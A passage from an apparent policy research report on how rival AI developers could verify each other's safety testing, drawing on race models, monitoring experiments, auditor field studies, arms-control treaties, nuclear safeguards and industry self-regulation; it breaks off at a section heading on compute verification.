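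The paper illustrates both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented this buildup. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 correctly showed the United States that it was narrowly behind in space, and set off a race. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because nobody can measure m for a historical race. The model also assumes that rivals are merely uninformed, whereas Khrushchev's boasts about missile production misled the Americans.

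Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in research and high when a race nears its end or a new technology is a version of an existing one. The last case seems to fit companies that train successive versions of similar models. A developer that expects its next model to build the one after it would also treat a small lead as decisive. Publishing capabilities may therefore be most dangerous under the same conditions that make promises hardest to enforce in the repeated game.

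A wide gap may not always calm a race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high. Their own model becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, because each side then bears less of the harm from its own risks. That assumption is probably closer to the situation in AI, where several companies use powerful models internally at the same time.

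None of these race models lets a competitor choose what to reveal. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter, even if nobody lies. In its simplest example, a cautious player picks whichever side, left or right, has the better worst outcome, and would go right. The other player then truthfully commits to a particular choice on the left, which rules out the worst outcome there. The cautious player goes left, and the other player gets 3 instead of 2. In the same way, B could truthfully reveal the one fact that persuades A to slow down.

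### Revealing effort without revealing capability

All of this concerns hidden information about capability. The case for detecting hidden actions, such as skipped tests, does not depend on A knowing how capable B's models are, so it is consistent to think that A should know more about B's precautions and less about its progress.

Knowing about a rival's safety conduct is more useful than knowing about its capability, but at present developers mostly learn about capability, because they can try out a rival's released model but can't see when the rival tested it. Some developers volunteer more information about capability, as OpenAI did when it published figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

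Revealing only the effort is harder. In the race with private information, A chose a safety level of half its capability. If B could observe that A's safety level was 0.75, it could work out that A's capability was 1.5. B could infer this because each company picks its own level of caution. If both followed the same fixed standard, B would learn only that A had complied.

Real disclosures would vary a great deal in what they gave away:

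| What B reveals | What A learns about B's safety effort | What A learns about B's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Its model's score on a hacking test | B ran the test | How well the model hacks |
| Dates of all tests and of first staff use | Whether B tested first | How often B finishes a new model |
| That it is applying safeguards required only above a capability threshold | B is following the rule | The model has probably crossed the threshold |
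| An assessor's quarterly "yes" to a fixed question | B kept its promise that quarter | Very little |

The capability checkpoints suggested for a pacing agreement belong in the third row, because anyone who hears that B has applied for a checkpoint's safety certifications can guess what its model can do. A fixed timetable for every developer would reveal less, but it would also make companies test some models that did not need it. Even then, others might take a "no" as a sign that B was in a hurry. The assessor would usually need to know what B's model can do to judge whether B's precautions were sufficient, but A would not need to know.

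Some agreements require rivals to know how far apart they are. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When leading brings large rewards, the size of the gap determines whether such a pact can prevent a race. A laggard that overestimated its chances would have little reason to sign.

### Revealing only if the other does

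Even if A and B both want to open their records, neither may want to go first. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies parties that can make their disclosures conditional on each other's.

In one example, two countries are on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 thinks that Country 2's army is probably weak, so it makes a poor offer. If the army is strong, Country 2 rejects the offer and fights. It could avoid the war by letting inspectors see its army, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Without an inspection, Country 1 would have to guess where to strike, and it doesn't try because a wrong guess would hurt it more than a right one would help. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries fight a war that both could have avoided. This trade-off between transparency and security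 has often arisen in arms control. An AI company faces it too if the logs that prove it tested a model also show a thief how to reach the weights.

Country 2 could admit the inspectors if Country 1 had already bound itself not to attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore give each party a commitment device, which fixes in advance what the party will reveal and how it will act, depending on the devices the others have chosen. If every party chooses the agreed device, they all reveal everything and act as agreed. If one party chooses a different device, the others punish that party and conceal their information from it.

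By the resulting theorem, these devices can sustain any feasible outcome if each party, knowing its own private facts but not the others', expects at least as much from that outcome as it could secure while the others punished it. These outcomes include efficient ones, some of which the parties could not reach by disclosing unconditionally.

The theorem works in the two-team example above, though DiGiovanni and Clifton don't apply it to an AI race. Let A and B each commit to complete safety if the other does the same, and to no precautions otherwise. Suppose B has a capability of 1.2 and doesn't know A's. If B accepts the bargain, it has a 60 percent chance of winning, with no risk of disaster. If it refuses, A races without precautions, and B's best chance of building a successful AI is 18 percent. A company with any other capability above zero would also do better by accepting, so the risk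 of disaster falls to zero. The companies only have to make their safety commitments visible and binding, and neither has to reveal its capability.

A binding device makes A's threat credible by removing A's freedom to forgive B, but it also forces A to race without precautions if anything goes wrong. Here too, a fine or a delay would be safer.

No company has such a device. Each party would also need to inspect the other's device and know that it governed the other's behaviour. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that such commitments face problems when parties can't fully inspect each other's code or can change it after the inspection. Companies have a similar problem because a board can change its mind. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present human institution or AI system has the necessary transparency and ability to commit.

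Conditional promises can also be circular, since A will reveal if B reveals, and B will reveal if A does. Early computer programs for such games avoided this by cooperating only with exact copies of themselves, an approach that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls brittle. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program instead cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise checks what the other program would do in response. This ends the loop but allows a little cheating, which can gain a player at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent of that payoff if ε is 1 percent.

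They also suggest a way for AI agents to inspect each other without leaking secrets. Copies of the agents would examine one another's code inside a secure box and report only the agreed outputs. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

Two companies could use a cruder method today by giving their test logs to an assessor they both trust, who would release a summary of both or of neither. Neither company would have to disclose first, but the exchange would not bind their later conduct. If the summaries showed that their models were almost equally capable, the companies would be in the race model's most dangerous position, so the assessor should probably report on their testing and leave out their models' capabilities.

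## Experiments with people: monitoring, disclosure and paid auditors

The theory behind modest monitoring and the theory that silence reveals bad news both rely on players who calculate well and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists have tested parts of both theories on people, mostly students playing for small sums. The best evidence on auditors comes from factories.

### Cooperating on an unclear signal

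Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, had 240 undergraduates play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, each player earned 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other player earned 15. After every round the game continued with probability 0.9, the same value as d in the example of companies A and B.

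In the main versions, players did not see each other's choices. Both saw the same number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. The number included a random error, and the researchers varied the size of that error between groups. To compare this with an audit, suppose players treat any number below 19 as an alarm. The table shows how often the alarm would go off when one player had defected and when both had cooperated. Payoffs run from 0, if both always defect, to 100, if both always cooperate.

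| Error in the signal | Defector caught | False alarm | Best payoff in theory | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100 | 84.5 |
| Small | 82% | 18% | 94.8 | 77.4 |
| Medium | 61% | 39% | 48.6 | 69.5 |
| Large | 55% | 45% | 0 | 46.7 |
| No signal at all | – | – | 0 | 27.0 |

Better monitoring led to more cooperation, and the differences between the first four rows are statistically significant. But cooperation declined much more gradually than theory predicted as monitoring worsened. Players fell short of what theory says is possible when the signal was clear, but exceeded it when the signal was poor.

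Relying on that second result would be unwise. In another version, players saw each other's choices but changed partners every round, so they had no future together to protect. They still scored 41.8, about the same as players with the large error. Payoffs in the first games were almost the same in every version, but with experience they rose where theory allows cooperation and fell where it doesn't. By the last game, 85 percent of players opened by cooperating in the versions where theory allows it, compared with 41 percent in the others. Good behaviour in the first months of a safety agreement may therefore be weak evidence that its monitoring is adequate.

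Most players also seem to have followed a simpler rule than the permanent punishments used in theory. In all but one of the versions with a signal, the rule that best described their play was to cooperate if the latest number was above a personal cutoff and defect if it was below. A and B would be following this rule if each suspended testing after a bad report on the other and resumed after a good one.

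### Giving the benefit of the doubt

In that experiment, players always did what they intended, and only the signal was unreliable. B could also break its promise by accident, for instance if a faulty access setting let engineers use a model early. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied this kind of error in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, with 384 people at a Harvard laboratory in 2009 and 2010. A computer sometimes reversed a player's move. The player knew when this had happened, but the partner saw only the final move and couldn't tell an accident from a betrayal.

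In the version most favourable to cooperation, a player could pay 2 points to give the partner 8. The researchers tried three error rates:

| Chance that a move is reversed | Moves that were cooperative | Kept cooperating after partner's first defection | Resumed cooperating after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Occasional accidents did not reduce cooperation, probably because players excused them. Many said afterwards that they had assumed a partner's first defection was an error. More frequent accidents did reduce cooperation, even though players were still fairly lenient.

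Leniency was also profitable. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how much each strategy would have earned against the mix of strategies people used at the highest error rate. Of the strategies in use, retaliating only after two defections in a row earned the most. Never forgiving a defection earned 19 percent less, and always defecting earned 29 percent less. Yet an estimated 23 percent of players always defected. Some of them hardly tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more.

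Patience with a rival can't replace adequate payoffs and detection. When the benefit of cooperating was only one and a half times its cost, cooperation could not be sustained in theory, always defecting earned the most, and the share of cooperative moves fell to 32 percent.

Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also found that people were more lenient when monitoring was imperfect. Their players sustained cooperation even when each received a signal that the other could not see. A and B would be in this position if each relied on its own sources inside the industry.

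A lenient rule can be exploited. If A reacts only to two alarms in a row, B can skip every second test. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that against a player who waits for two defections, alternating between defection and cooperation earns more than playing the same patient strategy. Their participants rarely tried such strategies and would have gained little from them. In the most favourable version, the best exploitative strategy the researchers considered would have earned 0.2 percent more than the best cooperative one. But the participants earned an average of only $22 for about 90 minutes, and a company that could gain three weeks on its rivals would look harder for weaknesses in the rule. A would be safer counting alarms over a year or more, whether or not they come in a row.

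### Readers who trust silence too much

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the prediction that people with private information will end up disclosing it. A sender with relevant information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then decided how to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of withheld information, at least without repeated feedback.

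The senders anticipated this. How much they withheld was closely related to how they thought receivers would react, and on average they were right.

Such a mistake would be costly in the earlier example, where four developers sell to a government department and all but D publish. Suppose the department expects any developer that doesn't publish to block 35 percent of dangerous requests, and so pays each one $35 million. C, which actually blocks 30 percent, then stops publishing and gains $5 million, while D, which blocks 20 percent, gains $15 million. The department overpays by $20 million in total, although nobody has told it anything false.

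Bad results can therefore stay private even if publishing is free and everyone knows that the company ran the test. One remedy is to make gaps easier to notice, for example with a standard list of tests on which each developer must either give a result or write "withheld". Feedback could also help, but someone who reads a safety report may never find out what the missing test showed. A rival developer is probably more sceptical than the public because it has run similar tests on its own models and knows what kinds of results a company might want to hide.

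### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. The regulator could fine or close a plant that broke pollution rules.

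Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. A plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year field experiment. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. For a randomly chosen half in each region, they changed four things:

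- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat rate, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to a random sample of sites and repeated the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a re-check was 20 percent.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

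Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less suspicion than very low ones. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), a modest drop. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

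Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest people. Their reports changed with their incentives, which is strong evidence that choosing a reputable firm does not guarantee reliable reports.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered, because every plant in the treatment group got all of it. Random assignment may have mattered because a plant could no longer dismiss its auditor to get a better report. Re-checks may have mattered because auditors feared that the regulator would drop anyone who was consistently wrong. Higher pay gave them more to lose if they were dropped. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right, but it comes from comparing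 the two years, and other things could also have changed in that time.

The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that a central fund would make AI auditors honest. An auditor with guaranteed pay and no re-checks could keep the money and write whatever was easiest. Duflo and colleagues mention Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

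Credit ratings provide some separate evidence that payment by the client distorts reports, though not from a randomised experiment. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

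### From factories and students to AI developers

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that auditors respond to how they are hired, paid and checked. Gujarat's rules already included qualifications, rotation and severe penalties, but false reporting was still widespread. The White House accord has developers hire their own auditors, which is the same basic arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

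Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI, which has only a handful of frontier developers and few assessors who can evaluate their models. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many audit firms. An assessor who offended one AI developer might lose a large share of the available work, now or later. Small numbers also make dishonesty harder to spot. Hundreds of readings bunched just below a limit are suspicious, but four or five passing results are too few to reveal such a pattern.

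Re-checks also deter an auditor less when it has few clients. If each audit has a 20 percent chance of being re-checked, an auditor with ten clients has an 89 percent chance of at least one re-check, while an auditor with two clients has a 36 percent chance. But with so few audits, it would be practical to re-check all of them.

The results of the student games are probably too optimistic, because AI developers have more at stake. The students also knew exactly how likely the game was to continue, whereas B may believe that the race is nearly over. And the researchers controlled the amount of error, but a real company can keep poor records and then ask for the leniency that people give to honest mistakes.

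The plants in Gujarat also faced a real threat of punishment. They presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. The White House accord does not provide for such a regulator.

The measurement would be the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to reproduce with AI. In Gujarat, a second team could go to the same place, take the same kind of sample and expect a similar number. Two honest assessors who ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may use different tests and reach different conclusions. If their pay depended on agreement, they might learn to give the expected answer. It would be much easier to re-check whether B finished a named test before its staff began using the model, because a second assessor could compare the same test records with the same access logs. Paying auditors for accuracy therefore makes more sense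 for checking hidden actions, such as using a model before a test is finished, than for judging how dangerous a model is.

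## The historical record: arms treaties and industries that police themselves

For decades, governments have tried to verify one another's conduct when a mistake could lose them a war, and some industries have tried to police their own members. Both have had far more at stake than the students in the laboratory games did.

### When inspection helps an attacker

Enough inspection would deter cheating on almost any arms treaty, yet states rarely accept it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security, since inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn where a country's defences are weak. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter a state from cheating, but not so much that its rival would rather attack.

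In their model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 in each period. One of them can secretly try to arm, and the other can inspect it. Suppose that the next period counts for 0.9 of this one, as it did for companies A and B, so lasting peace is worth 10 in total. Suppose also that:

- War now would be worth 6 to the inspecting state and 3 to the other, and would destroy the remaining 1.
- Once armed, the second state could get 7 from a war.
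- Each attempt to arm costs 0.1 and has a 20 percent chance of success.

The inspecting state can offer at most the 1 that war would destroy as a reward for compliance. The other state loses this reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, because success is obvious, or if the attempt fails and inspectors notice it. With q as the detection probability, cheating does not pay if:

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8q) × 1 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 3) − 0.1

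So q has to be at least 61 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

The security requirement limits what inspectors may learn. The inspected state could expel the inspectors and then arm, which would be worth about 3.3 to it. A deal has to give it at least that much, which leaves at most 6.7 for the inspecting state. But the inspecting state could take all of this period's benefit and attack in the next. If w is the value to it of a war with inspectors in place, it keeps the deal only if 1 + 0.9w is no more than 6.7, so w can be at most about 6.3. Inspections may therefore raise the value of attacking from 6 to at most about 6.3. If 61 percent detection requires access that would raise it to 6.5, no level of inspection will work.

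If inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In the repeated game between A and B, even certain detection was not enough once d fell below 2/3, because a cheat gained its advantage at once. Here the periods are short and arming usually takes several of them, so a state that spots cheating immediately is no worse off than it would have been without a treaty. This assumption fits a secret training run that lasts for months better than it fits a skipped safety test.

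### Battleships, palaces and missile factories

States can verify an arms treaty without inspectors if they can watch each other well enough from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships. These took years to build, usually in the open, so the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long. The same powers failed to limit aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it feared that France would lose faith in British protection if the French found out.

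Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, and unrestricted inspections could have shown this. But the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors needed to see the palaces where he lived and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes, which also protected him from assassination. Iraq obstructed these visits, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003. A company with honest reasons for secrecy can be misread in the same way.

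Better inspection methods can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. American officials knew some violations could go undetected under this system. Both sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

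Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. The evidence is also lopsided, since records of internal Soviet discussions are harder to obtain than American ones.

### Nuclear safeguards and what AI could borrow

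The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, and it can report violations to the UN Security Council. No single rival controls the agency, because its board has 35 members (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare the type, amount, form and location of the nuclear material at each facility, along with any changes since the last report. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then count items, take samples, and check seals and cameras. They must not miss the loss of enough material for a bomb, which the agency puts at roughly 8 kilograms for plutonium.

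*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) attributes much of the IAEA system's strength to cross-checking. Analysts compare what a country reports with what inspectors find and with outside information, such as trade news or tips from other governments. In 1992, for example, samples from North Korea showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

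The agency protects countries' secrets by keeping their declarations confidential and letting them object to individual inspectors. These protections depend on the agency staying independent. Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral monitor could in principle remove the trade-off they describe by reporting only whether a country had complied, but a country may still fear that its enemy has spies on the monitor's staff.

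The worst known failure came in Iraq before the Gulf War of 1991. The sites Iraq had declared passed inspection, while a secret programme elsewhere came very close to producing a weapon. B could similarly pass an audit of five declared models while hiding a sixth. The agency later gained wider access in countries that accept an additional agreement.

Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 safeguards tools and judged them by technical difficulty, the institutions they need, political support and how soon they could start. Many of the tools measure nuclear material, so they do not carry over directly. She discusses three others in detail:

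| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | News, research papers, patents, leaks and chip shipments, tagged by company and model | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports beyond legal duties | Extra disclosures on computing use, incidents, test results and audits | Medium, because developers have to agree |
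| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low, because a central body would have to demand it |

The IAEA's database automatically collects new items twice a day and ranks their likely relevance, but analysts still confirm or discard each one by hand. A similar database on AI developers could reveal that B had bought many more chips than it admitted, but it would be unlikely to reveal when B's engineers first used a new model unless someone leaked the date.

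Krawec's ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much cheating it would catch. The tool she rates easiest relies on information that is already public, while the one she rates hardest is the only one of the three that would make companies account for everything they have.

Even a full list of hardware would work less well than a list of plutonium. Taking 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store reduces the stock by that amount, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. Chips can be counted, but the same chips could train a declared model one month and a secret one the next. Inspectors would therefore also need to know what the chips had computed, a technical problem that several proposals for inspecting data centres try to solve.

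### Counting warheads without seeing them

The START treaties covered two countries that admitted having nuclear weapons. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia told each other twice a year how many long-range missiles, bombers and warheads they had deployed. They gave each missile and bomber an identifying number and reported when they moved it.

Each side could carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. If a tenth of the missiles had carried an extra warhead, ten random checks would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

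In nuclear arms inspections, the host country could cover its warheads so that inspectors saw how many there were but not how they were built. If the host claimed that an object on a missile was not a warhead, inspectors could test it with a radiation detector. Satellites monitored much of the rest, and each side promised not to interfere with the other side's satellites. Inspectors could confirm the count without learning how good the warheads were, and AI developers need a similar kind of check on one another's testing.

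No cheating on New START's main limits has come to light, but the treaty did not cover every nuclear weapon. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, notes that the treaty left out short-range weapons and some of the new types that President Putin had announced. It also did not count warheads in storage. An AI agreement that covered only released models would leave a similar gap, which would be much larger if the most capable models were internal.

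The inspections also depended on political goodwill. Both sides suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty's only extension expired in February 2026.

A government may also ignore violations it detects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington usually avoids confronting violators and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Supporters of arms control would dispute how often this happens, but a government that values a treaty has a reason to play down a violation, just as A has a reason to forgive B.

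### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. At first it did not even require regular declarations. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat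 institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

In the late 1980s the treaty's members began exchanging yearly declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks. Nobody inspected the sites to check the declarations, and the Soviet Union left its weapons programme out of its own. The members later spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that it would endanger biodefence work and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats. Without inspections, members could protect legitimate secrets, but they could also hide the weapons programmes that the treaty banned.

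Biological weapons work comes close to the worst case in Coe and Vaynman's theory. It can be done in small buildings and looks like medical research, and the laboratories hold valuable secrets. AI research is just as easy to disguise, but training a frontier model still requires a lot of hardware in one or more large data centres.

Inspectors might not have found the Soviet programme. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons work for years after the Gulf War, even with UN inspectors in the country. The inspectors uncovered it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. In both countries, an insider revealed what official channels had missed. This is a good reason to protect AI employees who report broken promises, but A could not rely on one of B's engineers coming forward at the right time.

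### Chemical companies that marked their own work

Public approval of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent during the 1980s, after disasters such as the gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution and safety that every member had to adopt.

The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no required results. A company could satisfy the demand for "ongoing reduction" of waste by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, though one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When researchers examined the programme a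 decade later, the association had never expelled a company for this.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. It weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join the programme. After it began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. In one comparison, the yearly rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while the members' rate rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have made careless companies look careful.

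When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. It is safer to conclude only that there is no sign membership reduced pollution.

Later research found worse results for pollution but better ones for accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for the kinds of company that chose to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent.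 A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants.

One possible explanation is that an explosion costs the company money and makes the news, while a slightly higher emission figure attracts little attention. If AI developers behaved similarly, a voluntary code might make them more careful about public failures without changing what they did with internal models. The chemical association later began to require outside checks. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that by 2002 it had introduced a security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

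### Nuclear operators that inspected one another

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each plant and compare its performance with agreed standards. The industry gave INPO the authority to press individual companies to change. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, attributes this to a belief that any one company's actions affect all the others.

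Safety and reliability then improved greatly. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, said in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that a typical reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91 percent when he spoke. He said automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average plant. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, Rees also judges it a success.

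These figures do not prove that peer review caused the improvement. The regulator also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did in the chemical industry.

The two schemes differed in several ways that probably mattered:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI under the 2026 accord |
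|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | The company itself | Staff from INPO and other plants | An auditor the company hires |
| What happens to a violator? | Help and gentle pressure | Pressure from other chief executives, or a report to the regulator | The accord sets no penalty |
| Is there a regulator behind it? | For pollution laws, but not for the codes | Yes, and it can close a plant | No agency supervises it |
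| What does a rival's accident cost? | Reputation | Reputation and money | Mainly reputation |
| Do members compete? | Yes | Much less | Intensely |

Operators had some reason to heed INPO's criticism because the regulator, the NRC, could act on it. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Such reports seem to have been rare, but every operator knew they were possible.

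Shared liability gave the companies a financial reason to watch each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the insurance of the plant responsible, all reactor owners help to pay. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, expulsion would be a severe punishment, but he is a fierce critic of the NRC, and an insurer would be a better source for this claim.

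If AI developers had to share the cost of one another's accidents, each would have a direct interest in whether the others tested their models. But each would also have a reason to keep quiet about a problem at another developer if revealing it might lead to a large claim, so the scheme would still need an outside check.

Competition is probably the hardest difference to overcome. Ellis lists regional companies with little competition, nearly identical technology and the absence of secrets among the things that set the nuclear industry apart. An engineer from one plant could inspect another without learning anything that would help take its customers. Engineers from one AI developer could not inspect another's training methods without learning something commercially useful, so AI developers would need reviewers who did not work for a competitor. But frontier AI has even fewer companies than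 nuclear power, and one developer's accident can damage all their reputations.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later drew similar lessons from a wider set of programmes. He wrote that effective schemes usually have outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and impartial checks on whether members comply. But the comparison between chemicals and nuclear power covers only two industries, which differ in at least five ways, so, like the Gujarat experiment, it can't show which difference mattered most.

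### What history does not record

Historians can study only the violations that somebody discovered. If Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had survived, the Biological Weapons Convention might now look like proof that countries keep their promises without inspection. For the same reason, the lack of known cheating on New START's limits is only modest evidence that nobody cheated. It is stronger evidence for the years before base inspections stopped in 2020 than for the years after.

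American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake before the 2003 war, when they treated the lack of evidence for active weapons programmes in Iraq as a sign of how well Iraq could hide them. On that reasoning, no inspection result could have counted in Iraq's favour. A would make the same mistake if it took every clean audit of B as proof that B had fooled the auditor.

The cases are also few, and researchers tend to choose them because they are famous and well documented. Successful deterrence leaves almost no records, since a government that decides not to cheat rarely writes down that inspectors were the reason. Industries that adopt safety codes are unusual as well. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where the public saw an industry as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. Such an industry might have improved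 under public pressure without a code, or might have adopted one mainly to relieve that pressure.

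## Technical studies: checking what computation was run

Counting a company's chips does not show what the company used them for. Since 2023, researchers have been designing ways for an outsider, even a rival government, to find out what a large group of chips computed without taking a copy of the model. Many of these methods have been designed but not built. They could help A find out whether B has a sixth, undeclared model, but they are less suited to finding out when B's engineers began using the five models it declared.

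### Why start with chips?

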